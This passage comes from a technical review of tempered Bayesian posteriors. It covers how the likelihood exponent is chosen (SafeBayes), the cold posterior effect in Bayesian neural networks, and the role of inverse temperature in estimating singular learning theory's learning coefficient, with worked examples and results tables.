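If many exponents predict equally well, predictive performance cannot identify the best one. In the correct model with 100 observations, the expected log-losses at η = 1 and at an infinite exponent differ by only 0.000025 nats. When McLatchie and colleagues chose η by leave-one-out cross-validation in small samples, the selected value was mostly near zero or infinite, and it was near zero less often as the sample grew. They call the problem ill-defined and note that if infinity has any chance of being selected, the selected exponent has infinite variance.

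The exponent that clearly predicts best can be misleading too, as it was in the misspecified regression by Ray and colleagues. With a true variance of 4, a model variance of 1 and n observations, an exponent of 1/(3n) gives the forecast a variance of exactly 4. With 100 observations, the forecast is only 0.005 nats from the truth. But the posterior variance of the mean is 3 however many observations there are. That is a standard deviation of about 1.7, while the standard error of the sample average with 100 observations is only 0.2.

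SafeBayes avoids this problem by scoring single parameters drawn from the posterior, but in this example it doesn't select the exponent with correct coverage either. With a flat prior, a random draw has an expected excess log-loss of (4 + 1/η)/(2n), which falls as η rises, so SafeBayes would tend to select its upper limit of 1 rather than the 0.25 that gives intervals of the correct width.

A tempered posterior also doesn't ensure that the forecast has the right spread. At any fixed exponent, the forecast approaches the KL-nearest distribution in large samples, and that distribution has the wrong variance here. McLatchie and colleagues point to a method by Wu and Martin that also applies the exponent to the distribution used for each forecast. For a normal model with variance 1, an exponent of 1/4 then gives a variance of 4.

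### Cold posteriors in neural networks

A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many settings of the weights, in proportion to their posterior probability. In 2020 Wenzel and colleagues reported the cold posterior effect: these averages often predict better at a temperature T below 1, the value that gives the standard Bayesian posterior. A temperature of 0.1 corresponds to an exponent of 10. At T = 1, the Bayesian average could even do worse than a single network trained in the usual way. Someone who would rather improve the model than temper the posterior might not expect this, because neural networks are already among the most flexible models in use.

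Ng and colleagues measured the effect on six tasks and proposed a way to find a good temperature with less computation. The usual grid search simulates the posterior at each of several temperatures and compares the predictions. Their method raises the model's probabilities to the power η and rescales them to add up to one. It then trains the weights and η together to maximize the likelihood, stops when performance on a separate validation set no longer improves, and simulates the posterior only once, at the resulting η.

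Rescaling makes η a measure of noise. For a normal model with variance s², rescaling changes the variance to s²/η, so the best-fitting η is s² divided by the average squared error. If the model assumes a variance of 1 and the actual errors have a variance of 1/4, this gives η = 4. A flexible network could fit the training data almost perfectly and push η towards infinity, which is a good reason to use a validation set to decide when to stop training.

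The table gives averages over five runs. In the first three tasks, the model predicts a number, and the score is the squared error in thousandths, so lower is better. In the others, it classifies images, and the score is the percentage it gets right.

| Task | Single network | Posterior at η = 1 | Estimated η | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 106 | 75 | 82 | 76 |
| Energy | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
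| Naval | 0.149 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| MNIST digits | 99.05 | 99.28 | 99.38 | 99.32 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 84.9 | 89.1 | 89.9 | 89.9 |
| CIFAR-10, with altered copies | 91.9 | 88.4 | 92.8 | 92.8 |

The estimated exponent did about as well as grid search in most tasks. Estimating it was four times faster for regression and eight times faster for classification, because the grid required nine simulations. On the concrete data, ordinary Bayes did slightly better, though the difference was within the variation between runs. The supporting theory covers only linear regression with normal noise, and Ng and colleagues tested only normal priors.

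The effect also occurs outside image classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested five temperatures for Bayesian networks that learn to play simple video games by trial and error, and found that they performed better at lower temperatures.

### Curated labels

Aitchison, in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020), traced the effect to the way people build benchmark data sets. Suppose three people label each image and the data set keeps only the images on which they all agree. If each labeller independently chooses a label with probability p, all three choose it with probability p³, so their agreement gives a likelihood with an exponent of 3. With two possible labels and p = 0.9, they agree on the more likely label 72.9% of the time and on the other 0.1% of the time. Among the images kept, 99.9% have the more likely label, so the labels are much less noisy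 than those of a single labeller.

Kapoor and colleagues, in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022), reach a similar interpretation without assuming curation. Tempering the likelihood at temperature T is equivalent to observing each training label 1/T times. If the prior treats all possible class probabilities for an image as equally likely, the average posterior probability of its observed label is (1 + T)/(1 + CT), where C is the number of classes. With ten classes this is 18% at T = 1, 55% at T = 0.1 and 92% at T = 0.01. With this prior, the ordinary posterior (T = 1) is therefore very uncertain even about the training labels. This calculation treats each image separately, whereas a real network also learns from similar images.

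The evidence that curation is the main cause of the cold posterior effect is mixed. According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification* (2022), Aitchison reduced the effect on CIFAR-10 by adding noise to the labels. Noci and colleagues produced the effect by curating artificial data more strictly, but did not find it in a real curated data set (*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, 2021). Aitchison expected other causes too, and predicted only that uncurated data would need less tempering.

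### Altered copies of the training data

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as crops and rotations. The copies are not independent observations, so it is unclear how much they should count. According to *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek et al., 2024), the usual implementation counts the training data too little, which weakens the likelihood. A cold posterior would then restore the missing weight.

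In Ng and colleagues' results, the best temperature on the grid improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.4 percentage points with augmentation and by 0.8 points without it. Marek and colleagues also cite an experiment in which turning augmentation off eliminated the cold posterior effect. But Nabarro and colleagues, in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021), built a likelihood that properly treats the altered copies augmentation produces, and the effect persisted. In radio galaxy classification, augmentation slightly reduced the effect. Noci and colleagues conclude that augmentation is sufficient for the effect but not necessary.

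### Priors and approximations

Most Bayesian neural networks give every weight the same normal prior, centred on zero. This prior isn't chosen to describe plausible networks, so it may favour poor ones. Noci and colleagues found a strong link between the prior and the cold posterior effect in a simple experiment. Fortuin and colleagues (2022) tried priors with heavier tails, and Ng and colleagues report that T = 1 then gave the best accuracy and log-loss, so a low temperature was no longer needed. However, those posteriors still tended to predict worse than cold posteriors with normal priors.

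*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* compared four priors under seven ways of approximating the posterior, on three image datasets without data augmentation. The choice of prior made little difference, but the cold posterior effect varied greatly with the approximation. It was strong for methods that treat the weights as independent, and weaker for methods that train a group of networks and push them apart. The experiments kept the settings of each prior fixed, so they don't rule out larger gains from carefully designed priors. They also covered only temperatures of 1 and below, so they could not have found a benefit from higher temperatures.

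One approximation can produce a cold posterior effect even when the model and the prior are correct. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, studied linear regression under an approximation that treats the coefficients as independent. Suppose there are two coefficients, each with a prior variance of 1, and the noise variance is also 1. The two predictors are equal in all 100 training observations, with an average square of 1, so the data determine the sum of the coefficients but not their difference. At a new point where both predictors are 1, the exact variance of the predicted mean is 2/201, or about 0.010. The approximation gives 2/101, or about 0.020, and a temperature of 0.5 corrects the error.

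At a point where the predictors are 1 and −1, unlike any of the training data, the exact variance is 2 but the approximation still gives 0.020. Correcting that would take a temperature of about 100. Odgers and colleagues prove that, when all coefficients have equal prior variance, the approximation is on average at least as uncertain as the exact posterior at points distributed like the training data. The best temperature therefore depends on where the analyst wants to predict.

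Approximation can't be the whole explanation, though. Ng and colleagues show mathematically that temperatures other than one can give better predictions even when the posterior is exact.

### Underfitting

*The Cold Posterior Effect Indicates Underfitting* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that there is no cold posterior effect unless the ordinary posterior underfits. A posterior underfits if some other distribution over the weights would do better on both the training data and new data. Misspecification alone is not enough to cause the effect, because a wrong model can lead to either underfitting or overfitting, as *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) explains.

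Ng and colleagues describe a related theorem, under which a likelihood exponent of one can be optimal only if updating on new data leaves the loss on the old data unchanged. If a new observation would improve the fit to the earlier ones, the posterior underfits them, and giving the data more weight should help.

The theorem narrows down the possible causes but does not identify a single one, because overestimated label noise, undercounted data, a poor prior and an overly uncertain approximation can all make a posterior underfit. Marek and colleagues likewise conclude that the known causes all seem to involve underfitting or overestimated noise.

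Zhang and colleagues also show that these cold posteriors are ordinary Bayesian posteriors under a different likelihood and prior. For regression with normal noise and a fixed variance, the new likelihood differs from the original only in its noise variance, so the sceptic's better model has the tempered posterior as its ordinary posterior.

Classification is less straightforward. The squares of the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 add up to 0.82, while the squares of 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 0.5. To get a proper likelihood, we have to divide the squared probabilities by their sum. The posterior then stays the same only if we multiply the prior by the corresponding sum for each training image. The new prior therefore depends on the training images and strongly favours networks that make confident predictions about them. It is mathematically a prior, but few people would have chosen it before seeing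 the images.

Kapoor and colleagues describe an alternative interpretation, which keeps the prior and treats the missing 0.18 as the probability of an extra outcome that never appears in the training data. In the curation example, this is the probability that two labellers disagree and the image is left out.

### Does temperature only correct a wrong model?

Pitas and Arbel (2023) argue in *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors* that temperature is not simply a fix for a wrong prior or likelihood. They trained ten networks on each of four image datasets and approximated the posterior around each network with a normal distribution. As the exponent grows, this approximation shrinks to the trained network.

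Accuracy was nearly always highest with the coldest posterior, so averaging over weights did not improve it. The exponent that gave the best log-loss was above, below or equal to one, depending on the data. A warmer posterior could make the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies better, but in three of the four data sets this reduced accuracy somewhat. A temperature that is best by one measure may therefore be poor by another.

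To test the label-noise explanation, Pitas and Arbel chose ten trained networks with similar training and test errors. They compared the approximate posteriors around these networks, using the same data, prior and exponent for all ten. At some exponents, the posteriors' test errors differed widely. Label noise cannot explain these differences, because all ten networks used the same labels. Pitas and Arbel attribute much of the variation to differences in the curvature of the loss around each network.

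The result shows that the best exponent for an approximate posterior can depend on which solution training found. It is weaker evidence about the exact posterior, which covers all the solutions and does not depend on a training run. Pitas and Arbel's explanation is that Bayes' rule was not designed to guarantee low error on new data. PAC-Bayes bounds give that guarantee, and they contain an exponent whose best value need not be one. In Pitas and Arbel's experiments, both a bound by Catoni and the test error fell as the exponent rose. However, such bounds are often loose, and the version they used to analyse curvature treats the network as linear near the trained weights.

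### Whether the two literatures conflict

SafeBayes recommends exponents of at most one, and research on neural networks often favours exponents above one. The main studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Grünwald and van Ommen's regression | Typical cold posterior experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Half the points noisier than the best constant-noise model assumes | Labels often cleaner than the model assumes |
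| Fault of the ordinary posterior | Overfits | Underfits |
| Better exponent | About 0.4 | Above one |
| What the exponent applies to | The likelihood | Usually the likelihood and the prior |
| Measure of success | Squared error | Accuracy and log-loss |

The theory behind SafeBayes allows exponents above one when the data are less noisy than the model assumes. In the earlier normal example, where the true variance was four times the model's, the critical learning rate was 1/4. If the true variance were a quarter of the model's, the critical rate would be 4. But this calculation is for a simple model and does not show that the exponents used for neural networks are below a critical rate.

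How success is measured also matters. Grünwald and van Ommen recommend small exponents for squared error, not for log-loss. Ng and colleagues point out that a posterior that concentrates on the KL-nearest parameter can have worse log-loss if a mixture of wrong distributions predicts better than the best single one. Research on cold posteriors mostly evaluates the averaged forecast, and a good score for that average is little evidence about the individual weight settings.

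Tempering the prior along with the likelihood can also remove the benefit of a small exponent in regression. In Grünwald and van Ommen's ridge regression, a small exponent helped by moving the posterior's centre towards zero. Tempering the prior too would have changed only the posterior's width, as with the normal mean earlier, so the average coefficients, and therefore the squared error of the predictions, would have been the same at every exponent.

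## The inverse temperature in learning-coefficient estimation

Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, a statistical theory of models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings can give the same predictions. It describes how the free energy of the ordinary posterior, with exponent one, grows with the amount of data. This free energy is hard to compute directly for a large model, but researchers can estimate it from the average loss under a tempered posterior, which is much easier to compute. They choose β to make the estimate accurate, not because they regard the tempered posterior as a better set of beliefs.

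### How volume shrinks near a minimum

Suppose a model has a single weight w between −1 and 1, and its expected loss exceeds the smallest possible value by w². This excess loss is below a tolerance ε if w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). If the excess loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4). The learning coefficient λ is the exponent on ε, so it is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴.

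| Tolerance ε | Length of the interval for w² | Length of the interval for w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

A smaller λ means that more weight settings remain nearly optimal as the tolerance tightens. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) interprets λ as the approximate number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time an already small tolerance halves.

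If a model has d weights and its loss curves upward in every direction, λ is d/2. Redundant weights lower it. For example, the excess loss (w₁ + w₂)² has two weights but λ = 1/2, because a change in one weight can cancel a change in the other. For w₁²w₂², the volume shrinks roughly as ε^(1/2) × log(1/ε). The exponent gives λ = 1/2 again, and the logarithm means that the multiplicity m, a second number in the theory, is 2 instead of 1.

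A smooth, invertible change of variables alters the curvature of the loss but not the learning coefficient λ. λ does depend on how the model turns weights into functions, so it measures complexity relative to a particular model. Lau and colleagues give the example w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. Here λ is 1/2 if the true function is f₁ and 1/16 if it is f₂, so by this measure the lookup table is less complex.

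### The free energy of the ordinary posterior

The marginal likelihood averages exp(−n × loss) over the prior. Settings whose loss is many multiples of 1/n above the minimum contribute almost nothing. Those within 1/n of the minimum make up a share of the prior proportional to (1/n)^λ, and minus the logarithm of (1/n)^λ is λ log n. In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), Watanabe gives the general formula:

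free energy ≈ n × loss + λ log n

Here the loss is the average training loss of the KL-nearest parameter, and the logarithm is natural. The full formula also contains −(m − 1) log log n and a random term that does not grow with n. For a regular model with d parameters, λ log n becomes (d/2) log n, the penalty in BIC. The 3 ln n in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression has this form with d = 6, because the best distribution there lay in a six-parameter model.

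The formula also predicts which regions of weights the ordinary posterior will favour. Suppose one region has λ = 50 and another has λ = 40 but a loss that is 0.001 nats higher per observation. With 10,000 observations, the second region gains 92 nats from its lower complexity and loses 10 from its worse fit, so the posterior favours it. With a million observations, it gains 138 and loses 1,000. The preference switches to the first region at about 117,000 observations. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of comparison to study networks that first memorise their training data and later learn the general rule.

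### Recovering λ from an average loss

Suppose that there is no sampling noise and that the excess loss is w^(2k) for some whole number k. The interval with excess loss below ε has length 2ε^(1/(2k)), so λ = 1/(2k). With a flat prior over a wide range, the tempered posterior is proportional to exp(−nβw^(2k)). We can find its average excess loss in three steps:

1. Write t for nβ, and let Z(t) be the integral of exp(−t·w^(2k)) over w.
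2. Substitute u = t^(1/(2k))·w. This gives Z(t) = C·t^(−1/(2k)), where C does not depend on t.
3. The average excess loss is minus the derivative of log Z(t), which is 1/(2kt).

Multiplying by t gives

nβ × average excess loss = 1/(2k) = λ.

The result holds at any β, as long as the range of w is wide enough for the posterior to spread out. If β falls by a factor of ten, the posterior spreads until the average excess loss is ten times larger, and the two changes cancel. If w is limited to values between −1 and 1 and nβ = 1, the posterior can't spread far enough, and the formula gives 0.25 for w² and 0.14 for w⁴, both too low. At nβ = 10, both values are correct to three decimal places.

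Convergence can be far slower when the multiplicity is above one. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) works out the case of w₁²w₂² under a normal prior with standard deviation 2. At nβ = 10,000, the formula gives about 0.43, while the true value is 0.5. The error shrinks only as 1/log(nβ), so reducing it to 0.01 would require an nβ of about 10⁴¹.

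### Where 1/log n comes from

To connect the average loss with the free energy, let F(β) be minus the logarithm of the prior average of the likelihood raised to β. Then F(0) is zero and F(1) is the free energy. The slope of F at any β is the average total loss under the posterior with that exponent, so the free energy equals the mean of this average loss over β from zero to one. The average loss falls as β rises, because a higher exponent puts more weight on parameters that fit the data better. It therefore equals the free energy at exactly one β between zero and one.

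For large n, we can find this β by comparing two formulas:

average total loss at β ≈ n × loss + λ/β

free energy ≈ n × loss + λ log n

They agree when β = 1/log n. This value does not depend on λ or the true distribution, so an analyst can use it without knowing either. Watanabe's criterion, WBIC, is the average total loss at this β. It requires one simulation, whereas computing the free energy from the whole range of β requires many. For a million observations, β is about 0.072 and nβ is about 72,000.

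### How tempering suppresses sampling noise

Even if the estimator gives λ at any β, sampling error is a problem when using the ordinary posterior, because the analyst knows only the training loss, which differs from the expected loss by chance. Under Watanabe's assumption of relatively finite variance, a parameter with expected excess loss K has a total excess loss of about nK on the training data, with a sampling error of order √(nK). At inverse temperature β, a typical K is λ/(nβ), so the total excess loss is about λ/β and the sampling error is about √(λ/β). The error relative to the total excess loss is therefore about √(β/λ).

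At β = 1 this ratio stays the same however much data there is. At β = 1/log n it shrinks as n grows, but slowly. If we know the training loss of the KL-nearest parameter, Watanabe's theorem gives

estimated λ ≈ λ + U × √(λ/(2 log n)),

plus smaller terms. U is a random number that averages zero over data sets and, if the model is realizable, has a variance below one. With λ = 10 and a million observations, the standard deviation of this error is at most 0.6. Halving it would take 10²⁴ observations.

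We can calculate the effect exactly in a small example. Suppose the observations are normal with mean zero and variance 1, and the model's mean is b², which cannot be negative. The expected excess loss is b⁴/2, so λ is 1/4. The table shows the estimates for a million observations when the sample average is one standard error below zero and when it is one standard error above.

| β | Sample average one standard error below zero | One standard error above zero |
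|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | −0.20 |
| 0.072 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

The estimate can be negative because some values of b fit the sample better than the true value does. If the model used the mean as its parameter, U would be zero, since noise that improves the fit of positive values worsens the fit of negative ones equally. Watanabe proves that U is zero for all regular models and for some singular ones.

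### Early tests and a known bias

The estimate also needs the training loss of the KL-nearest parameter, which is unknown in practice. Watanabe avoids needing it by computing the average total loss at two inverse temperatures and dividing the difference by 1/β₁ − 1/β₂. The unknown loss is the same at both temperatures, so it cancels.

He tested this method on reduced-rank regression, which predicts six outputs from six inputs through a product of two matrices. The true product had rank 3. He generated 100 data sets of 500 noisy observations each, fitted models of rank 1 to 6, and used β₁ = 1/log n and β₂ = 1.5/log n.

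| Rank of the model | Half the number of parameters | True λ | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.93 |
| 3 | 18 | 13.5 | 13.44 |
| 4 | 24 | 15 | 14.69 |
| 5 | 30 | 16 | 15.74 |
| 6 | 36 | 17 | 16.53 |

The averages were close to the true values, although estimates from single data sets varied with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.9. The parameter count would overstate the complexity of the largest model by a factor of two. In the same experiment, selecting the rank by WBIC gave the correct answer for all 100 data sets.

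WBIC has a systematic error as well as a random one. Imai (2019) shows in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* that WBIC overestimates the log marginal likelihood, and so underestimates the free energy. Apart from terms that grow more slowly than log n, the bias is the singular fluctuation ν from Watanabe's formula for predictive loss. Imai's correction estimates ν from the tempered posterior used for WBIC. For a regression on 42 pine samples, the exact free energy was 310.13, WBIC gave 308.09, and the corrected value was 310.10. For a second regression, the correction removed about two thirds of the error.

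The estimate of λ has a bias of −ν/log n if the baseline is the loss of the KL-nearest parameter. With a correct normal model, ν is 1/2, so a million observations give an estimate that is 0.036 too low, or 7% of the true value. Using the loss of the fitted parameter as the baseline removes this bias in a regular, realizable model, because the fitted loss is lower by ν on average. In a singular model, the bias and the drop in loss need not cancel. Watanabe warns that fitting can lower the training loss much further in singular models, and he advises against substituting the fitted parameter when evaluating them.

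### The local version for neural networks

A neural network has many minima, and no simulation could explore all of them. Lau and colleagues therefore define the local learning coefficient, or LLC, by the volume of near-optimal weights around one minimum w*. To estimate it, they sample weights w from a distribution proportional to

exp(−nβ × L(w) − (γ/2) × ‖w − w*‖²),

where L is the average training loss. The second term pulls the samples towards w*, and γ sets the strength of the pull. The estimate is

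LLC ≈ nβ × (average L over the samples − L(w*)).

They sample by stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. It starts at w* and repeats one update:

change in w = (s/2) × [−nβ × gradient of the loss on a small batch + γ(w* − w)] + random noise with variance s

Here s is the step size. A step takes about as much compute as a training step, because it uses a small batch instead of the whole data set. Lau and colleagues discard the early steps, during which the loss is still rising from its starting value.

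L is already an average, so n and β appear in the distribution, the update and the estimate only as the product nβ. *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark of samplers for this task, replaces n and β with a single setting. The sampler's average loss exceeds the minimum by the LLC divided by nβ. If the LLC is 60, this excess is about 0.0008 at nβ = 72,000 and 2 at nβ = 30.

The pull towards w* introduces a bias of its own. For a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature μ contributes

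½ × nβμ/(nβμ + γ)

to the estimate, according to a formula in Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. With γ = 1, a direction with curvature 0.001 contributes 0.49 at nβ = 72,000 and 0.05 at nβ = 100. Lau and colleagues prove that their average loss matches the free energy of the model with the pull included. That this gives the true LLC for a suitable γ is a conjecture, which their experiments support.

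Lau and colleagues warn that the sampler's estimate will be too low if the step size is too small or the run is too short. A step size that is too large pushes the estimate up or makes the weights diverge. The estimate can be negative if the sampler finds weights with a lower loss than w*. Increasing γ strengthens the pull toward w* and would help, but if γ is too large, the samples no longer reflect the shape of the loss. Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10.

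### The test on deep linear networks

Deep linear networks omit the nonlinear functions that ordinary networks apply between layers. They compute only linear functions, but their weights are highly redundant. Aoyagi derived an exact formula for their learning coefficient in 2024, which allows a direct test of the estimator.

Lau and colleagues drew random networks with about a thousand to 100 million parameters. For each, they generated 100,000 or a million inputs and used the network's own outputs as the training targets. They set β = 1/log n, so nβ was about 8,700 or 72,000, and γ = 1. The sampler took 10,000 to 50,000 steps, of which they used only the last tenth. The estimates closely followed the exact values at all sizes. They were also accurate at minima found by training, which suggests that using the fitted loss as the baseline introduced little error here.

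This is strong evidence that the sampler works in very high dimensions, but weaker evidence about real data, because the true function is in the model by construction. The targets contain no noise, so the sampling error that β = 1/log n is meant to suppress was largely absent. Watanabe's reduced-rank test did include noise, but its largest model had 72 parameters. Lau and colleagues had to retune the step size for different network sizes, and some runs diverged. Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest coefficient among all the best parameter settings, whereas each run estimates the coefficient at one of them. Lau and colleagues expect the difference to be small in these networks but have not proved it.

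### How researchers set β in practice

Many later studies do not use 1/log n. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) explains that SGLD behaves better at other inverse temperatures. Researchers instead tune nβ, along with the step size and γ.

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll et al. (2025) chose nβ and the step size by trying a grid of values on a few networks. They looked for a plateau, a range of step sizes over which the estimate stayed constant. Such a plateau shows that the sampler is accurate at a given nβ, but not that another nβ would give the same LLC.

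*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) used deep linear networks with known learning coefficients to narrow down the sampler's settings. Its main aim was to measure how much each training example affects a network, so it chose the final inverse temperature whose results best matched the effect of leaving examples out. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) rejected settings if the sampled loss had large spikes, did not level off, or levelled off at different values in separate runs. It leaves open how robust this procedure is.

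| Work | Inverse temperature | Strength of the pull γ |
|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, deep linear networks | nβ ≈ 8,700 or 72,000 | 1 |
| Carroll and colleagues | nβ = 30 | 0.01 |
| *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* | 10 to 10,000 tried, 1,000 chosen | 5,000 |
| Cai, test functions | nβ = 10,000 | 0.25 |

These values are far enough apart that it matters whether the estimate depends on nβ, although they are not directly comparable because the networks and loss functions differ. In the noiseless example with one weight, the estimate does not depend on nβ if the range is wide enough. But a real network has directions with a wide range of curvatures, and raising nβ makes more of them contribute to the estimate.

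Ji and colleagues measured this in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They computed the curvatures for each of its 144 components and applied the formula for a quadratic loss. The count rose roughly as the 0.6th power of nβ/γ over the upper part of the range they examined, so a hundredfold increase in nβ raised it about sixteenfold. It did not plateau, because there was no gap between large and small curvatures. They also found that SGLD under standard settings moved the weights by several times their typical size. An estimate from such a run describes a region where the model's predictions have changed.

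Choosing nβ is therefore a compromise. A low value reduces the effect of sampling noise, but the samples may lie so far from the minimum that the volume law no longer holds. A high value keeps the samples closer to the minimum but increases the effect of noise in the training data, and SGLD needs smaller steps to remain stable.

### Estimating λ from the variance of the loss

Another estimator uses the variance of the total loss under the tempered posterior instead of the average. The average contains the term λ/β, so its derivative with respect to β contains −λ/β². The variance equals minus this derivative, so multiplying it by β² gives λ. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Imai, 2019) proves that this estimate converges to λ as n grows if β is a constant divided by log n. The estimator needs no baseline, because adding a constant to the loss does not change its variance.

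Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, report that Imai's estimates vary a lot from sample to sample and that Watanabe's method has no established rule for choosing its two temperatures. Their estimator subtracts the training loss of the ordinary Bayesian forecast from WBIC and divides by log n. It had less bias and variance in simulations with a normal model and a mixture of two Poisson distributions. But it requires samples from both the ordinary and tempered posteriors, and its error still shrinks only as 1/√(log n).

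In a neural network, the sampler measures the loss on small batches, and differences between batches add to the variance. Cai tested this on an excess loss of w² with nβ = 10,000, averaging 64 noisy measurements at each sampled point. The noise in one measurement had a standard deviation of only 0.002, but the estimator multiplies the variance by (nβ)², or 100 million. The noise therefore adds 6.25 to a true value of 0.5, and the uncorrected estimate was 6.8.

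Cai's correction estimates the noise from the differences among the 64 measurements at the same point and subtracts it, which gave a corrected estimate of 0.58. Most of the remaining excess comes from the finite step size, since the exact value at that step size is 0.554. On networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, batch noise made up 55% to 78% of the uncorrected variance at the three stages of training that Cai examined in detail.

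If the network is not at a minimum, removing the noise does not make the result an LLC. Suppose the loss is linear near the current weights, with gradient g. The estimate based on the average loss is then −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, and the one based on the variance is the same size but positive. Both depend on γ, and neither measures how volume shrinks around a minimum. After one pass through the training data, Cai's digit networks gave an average of −3,161 with the first method and 1,385 with the corrected variance. A learning coefficient can't be negative, so the first result is clearly wrong, but the second could easily be mistaken for a real measurement.

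## Whether the learning coefficient keeps its meaning when no parameter is right

A misspecified network still has a learning coefficient λ. It describes how the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks around the KL-nearest setting, even if that setting doesn't match the truth. The usual estimator of λ depends on a link between this volume and the free energy, and that link can fail. Watanabe proved the link under a condition called relatively finite variance, which can fail when a model is both singular and misspecified. In a simple model where the condition fails, λ is 1/4, but the estimate is typically about 0.54 with a million observations and β = 1/log n. A much smaller β brings the estimate close to 1/4.

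### Relatively finite variance

Let f be the amount by which a parameter's log-loss on one observation exceeds that of the best parameter. A model has relatively finite variance if there is a constant C such that, for every parameter,

average of f² ≤ C × average of f,

where both averages are over the true distribution. Near the optimum, the average of f² is almost the same as the variance of f. The condition therefore says that a parameter that is only slightly worse than the best one on average must also have nearly the same loss on most individual observations.

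At an optimal parameter the average of f is zero, so the condition forces f to be zero. There may be many optimal parameters, but they must all give the same distribution, as Troiani and Murfet (2026) point out in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*.

A realizable model satisfies the condition. Its best distribution is the truth, so the ratio of another parameter's probability to the best distribution's probability averages one. This ratio is e^(−f), so the average of f equals the average of f + e^(−f) − 1. That expression is about f²/2 when f is small, so the average of f² is about twice the average of f. If the best distribution is not the truth, the ratio need not average one and this argument does not apply.

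A regular model also satisfies the condition, even when misspecified, because both averages grow as the square of the distance from the optimum. Van Erven and colleagues showed that, for bounded losses, the condition is equivalent to the central condition at some positive exponent. A model with bounded log-loss therefore satisfies both conditions whenever no mixture of its distributions predicts better than the best single one, even if the model is singular and misspecified.

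There is no guarantee outside these cases. In the abstract of the paper that introduced WBIC, Watanabe says the method works even for singular models that cannot represent the truth. But the proof assumes relatively finite variance, and Watanabe remarks later in the paper that such models do not satisfy this condition in general. Takio and Suzuki use "singular" only for irregular models that satisfy the condition, so their classification leaves out the irregular models that don't.

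Lau and colleagues note that the condition holds when another network of the same kind generates the training labels, as in their tests on deep linear networks. For real data, they say it is "unclear how reasonable" the assumption is. Recent extensions of the theory still need the condition or an analogous one. Troiani and Murfet assume it when they relate λ to the length of the shortest programs that produce the data. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the free-energy formula to agents that learn by trial and error, and requires an analogous condition at local minima that are not global.

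### A model in which the condition can fail

Suppose each observation is a pair of measurements with independent normal noise of variance 1, and the true means are 0 and c. The model has one parameter w and sets the means to w and w², so its possible pairs of means form a parabola. The KL divergence is half the squared distance between the true means and the model's means, so the best w gives the point on the parabola closest to (0, c).

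If c is at most 1/2, the closest point is the bottom of the parabola, at w = 0. There we can calculate

average of f = ½(1 − 2c)w² + ½w⁴

variance of f = w² + w⁴.

For c below 1/2, the loss is quadratic near its minimum and the model is regular. At c = 1/2, the quadratic term disappears and the average excess loss is w⁴/2. The variance of the excess loss is still about w², so the ratio of the variance to the average grows without limit as w approaches zero, and the model does not satisfy the relatively finite variance condition.

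This happens because the parabola, near its lowest point, almost coincides with a circle of radius 1/2 centred on (0, 1/2). When c = 1/2, the truth is at the centre of that circle, so moving along the parabola near this point changes the model's predictions but hardly changes their distance from the truth. The first predicted mean gets worse and the second gets better. These effects nearly cancel in the average loss, but the loss on a single observation still changes.

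For c above 1/2, the parabola has two closest points, at w = ±√(c − 1/2). They predict different values for the first measurement, so the condition fails for the model as a whole. But the model is regular around each point on its own.

| c | Best w | λ at each optimum | Variance of f divided by its average, near the optimum | Singular fluctuation ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (realizable) | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.5 |
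| 0.25 | 0 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 1/2 | 100 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1/4 | no limit | no limit |
| 1 | ±0.71 | 1/2 | 3 | 0.75 |

For c between 0 and 1/2, the critical learning rate from SafeBayes theory is 1 − 2c. It falls from 1 in the realizable case to 0.02 at c = 0.49, and at c = 1/2 no positive exponent satisfies the central condition.

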